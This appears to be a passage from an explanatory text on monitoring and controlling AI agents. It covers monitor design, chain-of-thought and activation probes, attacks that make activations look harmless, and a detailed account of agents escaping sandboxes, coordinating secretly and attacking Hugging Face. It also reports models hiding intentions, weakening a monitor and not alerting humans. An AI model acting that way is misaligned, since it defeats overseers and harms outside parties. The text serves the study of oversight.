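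Misses are harder to count than false alarms, because nobody reviews a sequence that raised no alarm. OpenAI therefore also sends on a random 5% of the activity that the lowest layer passes as clean. If reviewers found 2 harmful sequences in such a sample, the company could estimate that about 40 had got through. But the sample is little help in measuring very rare harm. The monitor in the example misses one harmful sequence in every two million, so a 5% sample would contain a miss only about once in 40 million sequences.

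### How quickly the alarm arrives

A monitor's alert is useful only if it comes in time. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reported that in March 2026 OpenAI's monitor reviewed the work of the company's internal coding agents after each session had ended. That may be soon enough for a ten-minute session, but in a session that lasts several days, the monitor could detect a problem days after it occurred.

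By October, OpenAI was checking its internal coding agents and its most advanced training runs at the end of each turn and whenever an agent condensed its earlier work to save space. NDTV Profit reports that the company was also moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. In September, a model in training reached the live internet from an environment that should have been closed. BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

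Eighteen minutes would be fast enough to save the engineer's deleted files, which the storage system keeps for 60 minutes, but it would have been too slow to stop the contest entry after the model had escaped.

The person who reviews the alert must also be able to act on it. Gaube and colleagues say that an overseer needs authority, skill and a correct understanding of the situation, among other things, and that an intervention must be available and suited to the case. An on-call engineer who gets the alert at 2:18 but has no permission to stop the agent is responsible for it without being able to intervene. Gaube and colleagues warn that such an arrangement creates an illusion of control.

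### What a monitor reads

In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, summarises its study based partly on 25 interviews with experts from AI companies, government, charities and universities. It lists four things an overseer can examine: an agent's actions, its chain of thought, its internal activations, and its messages to other agents.

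A model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts, can reveal a plan before the agent carries it out. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (March 2025) reported that models often stated their intentions plainly, for example by writing "Let's hack" before cheating on a programming task. A second language model could read this reasoning and flag the cheating. People could hardly have caught it by checking the work itself, which may run to more than 10,000 lines of complex code.

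When OpenAI penalised a model in training for expressing plans to misbehave in its chain of thought, most of the misbehaviour continued and the model learned to hide its intentions. OpenAI therefore recommended against putting strong pressure on the chain of thought in training. Using any source of evidence to penalise an agent risks teaching the agent to hide that evidence.

She may lose it without doing anything wrong. OpenAI's document on GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, reports a "substantial decrease" in how well a monitor can judge the model from its reasoning, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. That decrease makes it hard to interpret another OpenAI finding, that Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding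 tasks.

Suppose Sol misbehaved in 100 tasks and the monitor caught 80. If Astra misbehaves in 50 tasks and the monitor is equally good, it will flag 40. It will also flag 40 if Astra misbehaves in 100 tasks but the monitor has less information and catches only 40% of them. Astra also did better in OpenAI's separate alignment tests, so it probably does behave better, but we can't tell how much better from the fall in flags.

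*Activations* are the numbers that a neural network computes internally to produce an output. A small program called a probe can learn which patterns in them tend to accompany a behaviour such as deception. The lowest layer of OpenAI's system works this way. Probes take little compute and don't rely on what the model writes, but training them requires examples of the behaviour.

UK AISI concludes that today's oversight methods largely work well on today's systems but depend on properties that are likely to erode. It identifies more than twenty ways this could happen. For example, developers might switch to models that reason entirely in their internal states and write nothing down, though the experts disagreed on whether such models will become dominant. Some of the erosion could go unnoticed because few people routinely track the properties that oversight depends on.

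### Whether watching actions is enough

If the chain of thought becomes unreadable, overseers can still monitor the agent's actions and control them, for example by blocking a suspicious action, undoing it, or having the model produce a different one. The experts also disagreed on whether such monitoring and control will be enough to prevent harm.

There is a good argument that live monitoring could be enough. An agent can harm the outside world only by acting, so an overseer who sees every action and can hold each one back until she understands it doesn't need to know what the agent was thinking. Sistla and colleagues' system of disposable copies comes close to this kind of oversight for the movement of files.

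The overseer may not be able to meet the condition "until she understands it". If the engineer's agent makes the tests faster by removing a check, the action is visible, permitted and similar to the work she asked for. The agent's reasoning might include "this check is slow, and she probably won't miss it", which would reveal the problem at once. Otherwise, the overseer has to work out the effect of the change herself.

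According to UK AISI, the disagreement matters because, if monitoring and controlling actions is enough, developers can rely heavily on safeguards that operate while the model is in use. Otherwise, they need stronger evidence beforehand that the model itself is aligned, which brings back the prediction problem that Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum described.

Developers combine monitoring with other methods. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists it alongside alignment, sandboxing and safeguards that block actions. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) support such layering in *International AI Safety Report* because every method has flaws, and they describe the limits of monitoring as substantial. An agent may also be able to interfere with its monitor. NDTV's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Parts Of An Internal Monitoring System* reports that OpenAI disclosed two such cases in October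 2026.

### Detectors that learn what is normal

A detector for listed risks checks for specific signs, such as a password in an outgoing message. An *anomaly detector* instead learns what normal activity looks like and flags departures from it.

Suppose the engineer's agent deleted an average of 20 files per job over its 400 earlier jobs, with a standard deviation of 5. An anomaly detector might raise an alarm at anything above 35, three standard deviations above the average. If the agent starts deleting the archive tonight, the alarm goes off at the 36th file, whether or not anyone foresaw that an agent might mistake an archive for scratch space.

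But the alarm also goes off if the engineer has asked for a big clean-up. Agents often do new things for good reasons, especially when people give them new tools or harder jobs. The better an agent is at finding solutions nobody thought of, the more often such a detector will flag its best work, much as Deep Blue's strongest moves most surprise the novice.

The opposite mistake is harder to notice. If nobody removed the 8 jobs in which the agent switched off a failing test, the detector has learned that this is normal and may never flag it. So an anomaly detector can work without a list of harms, but only if there is good reason to trust its record of normal behaviour.

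OpenAI's probes look for patterns that people have already linked to misbehaviour. According to Diario TI, the company is still assessing whether the probes also detect unknown kinds of misbehaviour, which is one reason for the random 5%.

### The same behaviour for a different reason

Some harmful behaviour looks normal from outside. In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), Paul Christiano, founder of the non-profit Alignment Research Center, proposed detecting it by checking whether a model produces its output for the usual reason, even when the output itself is ordinary.

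Suppose an AI system guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. In training, it predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond is there. Later, it makes the same prediction because somebody has stuck a photograph of the diamond over the lens. This time, a different process inside the system produced the prediction. The hand-warmer taped to the thermometer posed the same problem.

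The method has three steps:

1. Collect a set of cases in which people are confident that everything was in order.
2. Find an explanation, in terms of the model's internal workings, of why it behaved as it did in those cases.
3. For each new case, check whether the same explanation accounts for the behaviour, and raise an alarm if it doesn't.

The overseer wouldn't have to think of the photograph in advance. She would need the trusted cases and a precise account of what counts as an explanation, and developing that account is a hard research problem. Experimenters have mostly used a simpler substitute, measuring how far a model's activations lie from those in the trusted cases.

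Early results were encouraging. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Alex Mallen and colleagues trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question. Given one untruthful case and one truthful case chosen at random, their detector rated the untruthful one as more anomalous 94% of the time.

That result is much weaker than the 95% in the example above, although the two figures are close. If the scores again form two bell curves of the same width, a threshold that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless cases would catch only about 19% of the harmful ones. To catch 95% of the harmful cases, the detector would have to flag 29% of the harmless ones, or about 290,000 sequences in a million. A detector can therefore be good at separating equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases but of little use for finding ten harmful cases in a million.

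In 2024, the research group EleutherAI reported less encouraging results than earlier work had. Its detectors did very well on many tasks but not all. Methods that tried to trace how the model reached its output did not consistently beat simpler ones that looked only at activations, so the "mechanistic" part of the idea had not yet been shown to improve detection.

Monitoring a model's activations is less reliable against an adversary. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024), Luke Bailey and colleagues showed that attackers could get harmful output from a model while its activations looked harmless. The attacks defeated both anomaly detectors and probes, often cutting a probe's detection rate from 100% to zero. But on a complex task, writing database queries, the model performed worse when its activations also had to look harmless. If this holds for other difficult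 tasks, agents may find it hardest to evade monitoring during the most dangerous kinds of work.

### A running estimate of risk

In *CENTRY*, Banerjee and Raju (2026) propose a system that keeps a continuous estimate of risk, rather than an alarm that is either on or off, and restricts the AI system as the estimate rises. They define risk as expected harm, which is the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability. If a job has a 1% chance of causing $10,000 of damage and a 0.1% chance of causing $500,000, the risk is $100 + $500 = $600, most of it from the less likely accident.

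The monitoring system repeats a cycle of four stages. It predicts how the AI system and its surroundings will interact next, then measures *surprise*, the gap between that prediction and what it observes. It looks for an explanation in the AI system's data, hardware or model, and then updates its beliefs. It keeps slowly changing estimates for these three sources separate from its estimate of the current situation, so that a brief anomaly counts less than a lasting change. If the estimate for the data rises, for example, the monitoring system can change which data the AI system uses.

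Banerjee and Raju prove several guarantees about the method, including some on detection delay and false alarms, each under stated assumptions. They acknowledge that the system does not observe the true probabilities or size of the harm and has to infer the risk from behaviour.

This design depends on forecasting much more than an ordinary alarm does, because it must predict normal behaviour at every step. Like any anomaly score, surprise can also flag harmless behaviour and miss harmful behaviour. It would be high for an agent that finds an unexpectedly good way to speed up the tests, but low for one that has quietly switched off tests for months. Whether the risk estimate can separate these cases depends on its other evidence, such as records that connect past behaviour with its causes.

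Banerjee and Raju call their three sources a deliberately restricted first approximation. They leave out the setting in which people use the system, the tools it has and the quality of human oversight, though they say others could add these. The omitted sources may matter most for the engineer's overnight agent. If somebody gives the agent the password to the customer database, it becomes a far greater risk even though the model and hardware are the same, and the engineer could know that before the agent does anything surprising.

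## The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI assigned many agents to break into software, switched off some of their usual safeguards, and relied on sandboxes to contain them. From July 11 to 13, several hundred of these agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI intended the attack or noticed it at the time.

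Two reports came out on August 26. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) covers the whole incident, while *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, concentrates on what the agents did between July 7 and 13. METR's three investigators, one of them from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, which were so long that they delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. That model was one of the two involved in the attack, and the investigators can't rule out that it misled them. They didn't examine OpenAI's safeguards or remedies. METR's counts of what the agents did therefore have some independent support, but the evidence about what would have stopped them comes mostly from OpenAI.

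### What the test was for

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks that each require an agent to attack a program using one particular flaw. OpenAI runs such tests before a release to find out how capable a model is and which safeguards it will need, so the incident happened while the company was gathering evidence for a forecast. To measure the models' full capabilities, OpenAI turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran an internal research model that OpenAI had never planned to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

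The overseers relied mainly on restricting what the agents could do. Each agent worked in its own sandbox with no direct route to the internet. OpenAI had designed these controls partly to stop unauthorised connections, so it expected that an agent might try to make one. It also had a tool that monitored the network for suspicious activity. But its monitoring of chains of thought had focused on internal coding agents and didn't cover these runs.

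### Eight days

| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since the breach began |
|---|---|---|
| July 8, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet | 76.5 hours before |
| July 11, 04:38 | Agents first obtain secret data from a Hugging Face server | 0 |
| July 11, 16:07 | An agent first runs its own commands on a Hugging Face server | 11.5 hours |
| July 13, 00:50 | Agents copy private source code | 44.2 hours |
| July 13 | Hugging Face cuts off their access | 2 to 3 days |
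| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 5 days |
| July 19, 12:03 | OpenAI's monitoring tool raises an alarm | 199.4 hours |
| July 19, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the runs | 205 hours |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were involved | 9 days |

Hugging Face detected the attack first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's anomaly detector, which uses language models to sort security signals, flagged the intrusion. Hugging Face closed the security holes, replaced the stolen passwords and rebuilt the affected machines without knowing whose agents had attacked it or which model they ran.

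The day after that disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI's alarm on July 19 went off because agents were breaking into its own research systems, not because of the attack on Hugging Face. The agents read 956 stored secrets in those systems in the five and a half hours before staff began stopping the runs. On July 20, investigators found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had saved. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack.

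OpenAI blocked the test that day and made the incident public on July 21 (OpenAI, 2026). By July 23 it believed it had shut down everything running that family of research models, but on July 29 it found one more version still in use.

The detection delay was 199.4 hours, and the response took at least another 5.6. Unlike a password, which can be replaced, source code can't be taken back once it has been copied, so the first clearly permanent harm came no later than 44.2 hours in. METR puts the first downloads of private datasets even earlier, on the morning of July 11, only hours after the breach. The time condition requires detection and response to finish before the first permanent harm, but together they took at least 205 hours, so OpenAI missed it by nearly a week.

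At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped running at once, including the most important coordinators of the attack. METR doesn't know why. The attack was already fading when Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents, so the agents could have done more damage than they did.

### What nobody had on a list

Much of this was foreseeable in general terms. AI researchers have known for many years that models look for ways to score well without doing the task, and ExploitGym was meant to test whether models were good at breaking into systems. The Decoder notes that METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May, had documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies.

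Cooperation on this scale was new. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to have no contact with each other, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 joined the attack. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others, and some agents gave up their own chance of passing the test to run experiments for the group.

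Forecasts based on single agents can be badly wrong when agents share their discoveries. If tests had shown that 1% of agents would attack an outside company, the expected number of attackers among 1,200 agents would be 12, with almost no chance of more than 30 if each agent acted independently. But the agents weren't independent, because anything one of them discovered was soon available to every agent on the board. On the morning of July 11, after one agent's discovery, the share of active agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%.

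The agents were also wrong about their situation, which makes them even harder to predict. Within hours of finding each other, they knew how to produce the correct answer to any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that a grader would check how they got the answer. OpenAI's version had no such check, so they could have submitted their answers and received full marks. Instead they spent days trying to get around the check they expected, and METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the grader. OpenAI's report puts more weight on the search for solutions. METR looked at 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, and classed the grader as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. A forecaster who understood the real incentives perfectly would probably have expected the agents to stop on July 9.

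### Would a better forecast have helped?

A cruder forecast might have been good enough. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the board when they had more time to work. Anyone with these figures on July 7 could have predicted that persistent agents with impossible tasks would look for a way out, and could have removed those tasks.

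OpenAI's review of its training records supports the same conclusion. In one of the runs that produced the research model, attempts to probe forbidden parts of the system became more common as training went on, and cases of agents sharing data they weren't supposed to share rose sharply. But the company found these trends after the attack, when it knew what to search for. METR didn't investigate how the behaviour arose in training.

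The UK AI Security Institute's report of August 2026 found 19 unsanctioned actions in cyber tests run under deliberately permissive settings. They occurred in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. At that rate, about 820 of 10,000 similar runs would contain at least one such action. The rate may not carry over, and it can't be compared with METR's 700 in 1,200, because METR counted only agents that had already joined the board. But an overseer who launches tens of thousands of agents under loose settings hardly needs a precise rate. She should assume that some of them will misbehave and ask what they could reach.

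By July 7, OpenAI had something better than a forecast anyway, because its agents had already done much of this.

### Three earlier warnings

On May 26, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board and instances of forbidden internet access. On June 27, the network monitor raised an alarm. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and to agents using a message board, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On July 5, after agents had overloaded an internal service, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took the service offline and rebuilt it, and cyber tests resumed two days later. The leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know that the message board existed or why it mattered.

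Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed and failed to act on. The failure to act is hard to dispute, because the June 27 alarm came two weeks before the breach and the people who responded to it worked out what was going on.

OpenAI claims that its current chain-of-thought monitor, had it been running, would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That would have been early enough to prevent it. But OpenAI made this claim after it knew what the agents had done, and nobody outside the company has checked it. OpenAI also might not have acted on the page, since it had let the run continue in June.

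The new rule for responding to alerts may therefore matter more than the monitor. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging a problem. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, it expects them to pause the activity. In June, the activity continued unless responders found a reason to stop it. The new rule will interrupt some harmless work, because it is hard to rule out a problem in a complicated run within half an hour.

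The other improvement is to treat the escape itself as the harm to detect. The overseer then has 76.5 hours before the first secret leaves Hugging Face, which is easily enough for an hour of notification and review. If she waits for signs of an attack on somebody else, she may have only minutes.

An overseer can't expect the agents to raise the alarm. METR searched the transcripts for agents that considered telling a human what the others were doing. It found between three and six, and none of them told a human. Many agents knew the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

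### Would a tighter bound have held?

If the agents had been unable to reach the internet, Hugging Face would have been safe from them regardless of their beliefs, goals or messages to each other. Of the three remedies, blocking internet access has the strongest case because it works even if no one foresees that the agents will cooperate.

OpenAI wrongly thought it had such a bound. After the July 5 alarm, it repaired the weaknesses it had found and erased the old message board, but another flaw remained. The earliest agents in METR's dataset started at about 21:00 on July 7, and OpenAI's log records successful internet access about three hours later, at 00:06.

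This problem is worse in a cyber test. To know whether a sandbox will hold a model, the overseer needs to know how good the model is at getting past security, which is what the test is meant to measure. She can avoid needing this answer in advance by assuming that the model will defeat any single control and removing whatever the agents don't strictly need. On July 20, OpenAI blocked all outbound network access from its research sandboxes. Some jobs are impossible under that rule, which is why the company had previously allowed limited access.

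OpenAI now plans to put two separate layers of network isolation around high-risk work, forbid even indirect internet access, and have its own models regularly attack its defences. A second layer helps only if the discovery that defeats the first doesn't also defeat the second, and agents that share discoveries are unusually good at combining them.

There is also some evidence that agents can be made less inclined to escape. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software from OpenAI's coding product cut the models' tendency to compromise forbidden systems by a factor of more than 100. With many agents, however, the remaining risk can still be substantial. If one agent in 1,000 would otherwise find a way out, about 20 in a group of 20,000 would. A hundredfold reduction lowers the expected number to 0.2, which still leaves about an 18% chance that at least one does. One could be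 enough, since in July one agent's discovery let hundreds get out.

### The pauses

On July 25, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026), the company later also paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until August 28.

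OpenAI extended chain-of-thought monitoring to training and testing, aiming to cover every model that has access to tools. It is also building a way to shut down runs automatically if nobody answers a page.

These changes didn't end the escapes. The Press Trust of India reported that on September 20, an agent in a training run got past its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, and then said it would pause all other training, testing and use in which its most capable models had access to tools. Reuters reported later that month that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

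The September escape is discouraging evidence about bounds. The evidence about alarms is more encouraging, since detection took 15 minutes that month, compared with more than eight days in July. However, one quick detection doesn't establish a rate.

### What a safety case still has to predict

In September 2026, OpenAI said that developers should have to produce a safety case before a frontier training run continues. A *safety case* is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Like the 30-minute rule, this requirement would shift the burden of proof toward showing that the system is safe, but it would apply before any alarm has gone off.

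Suppose OpenAI had written one on July 7, before restarting ExploitGym. It would have needed claims something like these:

| Claim | What the claim predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The agents can't reach the internet | The sandbox will withstand a model whose skills nobody has fully measured | They reached it in about three hours |
| The agents work alone | No shared system will let them exchange messages | About 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files |
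| Staff will stop a dangerous run in time | The monitor will react, and people will act on it, before the harm is permanent | 205 hours passed |
| The worst outcome is a spoiled test | Nothing the agents can reach would let them harm anyone else | They copied another company's private code |

These claims are predictions about the model's abilities, the strength of a bound, the behaviour of staff and the consequences of a failure, not about particular actions. A safety case depends on such predictions and can only state them where someone can check them. That would have helped here, because OpenAI's own records already contradicted the second claim, and an honest reviewer who looked up the June 27 alarm would have had to strike it out.

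Someone still has to think of writing the claim down. If no one had ever seen agents leave each other messages, "the agents work alone" might have seemed too obvious to include. A case based on a broad bound is less prone to such omissions than one that lists bad behaviours and argues that each is unlikely.

Unlike a finished model, a model in training keeps changing after reviewers examine it, and OpenAI's records show how much an agent's habits can change during a run. The safety case therefore has to include either a prediction of how far the model's skills and habits could shift before the next check or a list of measurement results that would invalidate the case. For example, the case might lapse if agents start probing forbidden systems twice as often as they did at the last review. OpenAI's plan includes thresholds for intervening during a run.

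Someone must also be willing to enforce such a threshold when the run is going well. The staff who found the message board in June decided that the run could go on, which is a reason to give people outside the project the power to reject a safety case.

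## Emergency plans for nuclear reactors and for AI

Even a carefully reviewed safety case can be wrong, so operators also need a plan for emergencies that the safety case ruled out. Nuclear engineers have been writing such plans for decades. They rewrote them after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, when operators misunderstood what was happening and turned down the pumps that were cooling the reactor.

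### Three Mile Island

At 4:00 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the pumps stopped feeding water to the steam generators of a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically within seconds. But a reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, and the core melts if water doesn't carry the heat away. A relief valve had opened to let off pressure and then stuck open, so cooling water was escaping through it. The operators thought the valve had closed because of a light on the control panel, but the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close.

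About two minutes later, emergency pumps automatically began to replace the lost water. The operators soon cut them back because the water level was rising in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the system's pressure, and their training had taught them not to let it fill up. The level was rising because the leak was at the top of that tank and steam forming elsewhere in the system was pushing water up into it, but the operators took it to mean that the reactor had plenty of water. The leak continued for more than two hours before anyone blocked it, and about half the core melted.

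The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that mechanical faults started the accident and human errors made it much worse. The operators' instructions were partly to blame. As Lochbaum (2016) explains in *Severe Accident Management Guidelines for Nuclear Plants*, workers at the time had to diagnose the cause of an accident before they knew which steps to follow. Even a correct diagnosis didn't help much if the equipment they needed was broken or missing.

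### From events to symptoms

Procedures like these are *event-based*. Each covers a particular accident, such as a burst pipe, and the operator has to choose the right one. After Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required *symptom-based* procedures, in which operators start from the instrument readings and restore whichever vital function is failing, whatever the cause. In *Supplement 1 to NUREG-0737*, Eisenhut sent the plants' owners the NRC's requirements for better emergency procedures, for control-room reviews, and for displays of the most important readings.

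Suppose a reactor's cooling water is at 305°C and 150 bar, about 150 times normal air pressure. Water at that pressure boils at about 342°C, which leaves a margin of 37 degrees. Then a relief valve sticks open and the pressure falls to 90 bar, where water boils at about 303°C. The cooling water is now about 2 degrees above its boiling point, so it is turning to steam.

An operator with event-based procedures might respond like this:

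1. She compares the readings with the accidents on her list. The falling pressure suggests a leak, but her procedure for leaks describes a falling level in the pressuriser, and the level is rising.
2. The light indicates that the relief valve is closed, so she rules that out too.
3. She decides that the system has too much water and cuts back the emergency pumps.
4. The leak continues, and the core loses its cooling.

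With symptom-based procedures, she doesn't need to explain the readings:

1. She checks the boiling margin, which is below the required minimum of, for example, 15 degrees.
2. She runs the emergency pumps at full flow and doesn't reduce them until the margin has recovered.
3. She checks whether the steam generators are removing heat. If they aren't, she gets water to them with any pump that works.
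4. She looks for the leak while the pumps keep the core covered.

She would take the same steps for a cracked pipe or a failed seal. Many plants still have event-based procedures for cases where the diagnosis is clear. Operators following one keep checking the vital functions and abandon the procedure if any of those functions starts to fail.

### What the designers still had to know

The designers had to decide which functions are vital. One common type of American reactor has six: stopping the chain reaction, cooling the core, removing heat through the steam generators, protecting the reactor vessel, protecting the containment building, and keeping the right amount of water in the system. The designers also had to know which instruments reveal the state of each function. The light at Three Mile Island did not reveal the valve's position because it showed only the command sent to the valve.

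They also had to know what equipment would be enough, which is a consequence prediction. A reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power still produces about 1.5% of that, or 45 megawatts, an hour after it shuts down. Heating a litre of cold water and boiling it away absorbs about 2.6 megajoules. If boiling water does all the cooling, the reactor needs 45 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 17 litres a second. After a day, the heat is down to about 0.4% of full power, and 5 litres a second is enough. An engineer can choose a pump from these figures without knowing why the usual pumps have stopped.

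The pump also has to keep working through whatever stopped the others. In March 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of its backup generators. The operators knew that the reactors needed cooling, but they had lost many of their instruments and most of their means of cooling the reactors, and three cores melted.

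The following year, the NRC ordered American plants to prepare for natural disasters worse than those they were designed to withstand. Plants now keep portable pumps, generators, hoses and cables in protected storage, and two national depots can send more. Operators had to work out practical details, such as whether the hoses would fit and whether a truck could get through, but they didn't have to predict which disaster would come.

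No American power reactor has had a meltdown since the one at Three Mile Island in 1979. This is encouraging, but symptom-based procedures aren't the only reason. The NRC reported substantial changes across the industry in the ten years after that accident, and meltdowns were already rare before it.

### Plans for losing control of AI

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), by Somani, Friedman and colleagues at the research institute RAND, examines what a comparable plan for AI would require. It defines *loss of control* as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that the idea already appears in a California bill and in some AI companies' safety policies. But Somani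 and colleagues found no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response, and no consensus on the best warning signs.

Somani and colleagues want developers to write escalation protocols, practise them regularly, and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. Governments would agree on criteria for detection and consider making developers report incidents. These proposals describe what a plan should contain, but operators still lack an equivalent of the boiling margin. They also warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the risk, so a plan triggered too late may not help.

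Ross Gruetzemacher's framework (2026) begins once an AI system is operating outside human control. It divides the work into response (containing the system and neutralising the threat) and resilience (preparing infrastructure and institutions to limit the damage). But it is difficult to tell when control has been lost. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) suggests that people would probably lose control gradually and then suddenly. If so, those who wait until they are sure may have few options left.

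The institute's main report on the subject, *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), focuses on earlier signs. It applies "indications and warning", a practice intelligence agencies use to spot preparations for an attack. An analyst lists observable signs in advance and watches for them. This is closer to a symptom-based plan, although the analyst chooses the signs with a particular danger in mind.

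China has added AI to its general disaster planning. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), its national emergency plan of February 2025 includes AI security incidents, and a national standards committee issued an emergency guide for generative AI services that September. With a general plan, much of the organisation can be the same for an AI incident as for a flood. But the category "AI security incident" is defined by cause, and if a power grid starts failing, officials may not know for some time whether AI is involved.

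The most drastic measures apply to a single scenario, in which a malicious AI has spread around the world. 112.ua's *Rand Corporation on the AI disaster response plan*, a news report based on an article in Vox, describes three last resorts that RAND has analysed: using another AI to destroy the first, shutting down the internet, and disabling electronics with the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion. Only governments could order the last of these. They would have to be extremely confident that they were facing this scenario, since an internet shutdown would cut off hospitals and banks even if there were no such AI. Running a reactor's emergency pumps needlessly usually does much less damage.

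RAND has also run exercises in which people manage an imaginary crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes one about a robot insurgency. Participants wanted a detailed response plan in place before the crisis, fast analysis of AI and cyberattacks, and more resilient infrastructure, which would be just as useful without an insurgency.

### Assuming that agents will surprise people

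On May 1, 2026, six security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), a guide for organisations that use AI agents. The agencies advise organisations to "assume that agentic AI systems may behave unexpectedly and plan deployments accordingly" (reprinted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals). Until security practices and standards mature, they advise putting resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. They also recommend starting with clearly defined, low-risk tasks.

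This advice needs no trigger, because organisations are supposed to follow it from the first day. The people who deploy the agent carry it out, and they mainly limit the agent's access. The engineer, for example, would let her agent work on a copy of the code, without the database password, and would spend time each morning checking the changes and moving them to the real system.

The agencies share Wildavsky's preference for resilience, but they also recommend anticipation. CISA (2026), the American cybersecurity agency, lists "comprehensive threat modeling" among the recommendations, along with continuous monitoring. Threat modelling means working out in advance how things could go wrong. It can show an organisation where to put its limits, and the reversible set-up then guards against some of the threats the modelling missed.

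The advice is less useful for an agent whose job is to do something that can't be undone, such as sending sales emails. The company then has to hold the emails for approval, limit who can receive them, or accept the risk.

### Control incidents

The American practices published on October 16, 2026 are much closer to a reactor's emergency procedures. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is a voluntary document, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. (NIST is the US standards institute and the NSA is an intelligence agency. All three use the Trump administration's term for AI, "super intelligence".)

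The agencies define a *control incident* as an incident in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits on the task or the measures that keep it under human oversight. Their ten practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that developers should design their controls on the assumption that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in them. Developers who do this don't need to forecast which agent will escape, or how.

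According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, developers should have shutdown policies for unintended activity, control failures, and monitors that stop working or show signs of tampering. These are mostly symptoms, which a responder can act on without knowing the cause. If a monitor stops working, she shuts down the affected agent, whether the agent disabled the monitor or the disk filled up. By contrast, OpenAI's staff let a suspicious run continue before the Hugging Face attack.

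Deciding whether an action was "uninstructed" still requires diagnosing its cause. If an agent follows instructions that someone planted in a web page, the agencies count its actions as instructed, so this isn't a control incident. Suppose the engineer's agent starts sending customer records to an unknown address at 2:00. The network log could look the same whether the agent was following a planted instruction or acting without one, and finding out which might take days. The answer is useful later for deciding what to repair and whom to warn, but waiting for it would be a poor reason to delay cutting the connection.

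According to National Law Review, developers following these practices can stop the affected runs automatically, pause similar agents, revoke any passwords the agent has used, and rebuild the systems it compromised. Before restarting, they should check that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms all work. They should also check, for instance by replaying the incident, that the strengthened controls would have caught it. Senior leaders have to be satisfied with the remaining risk.

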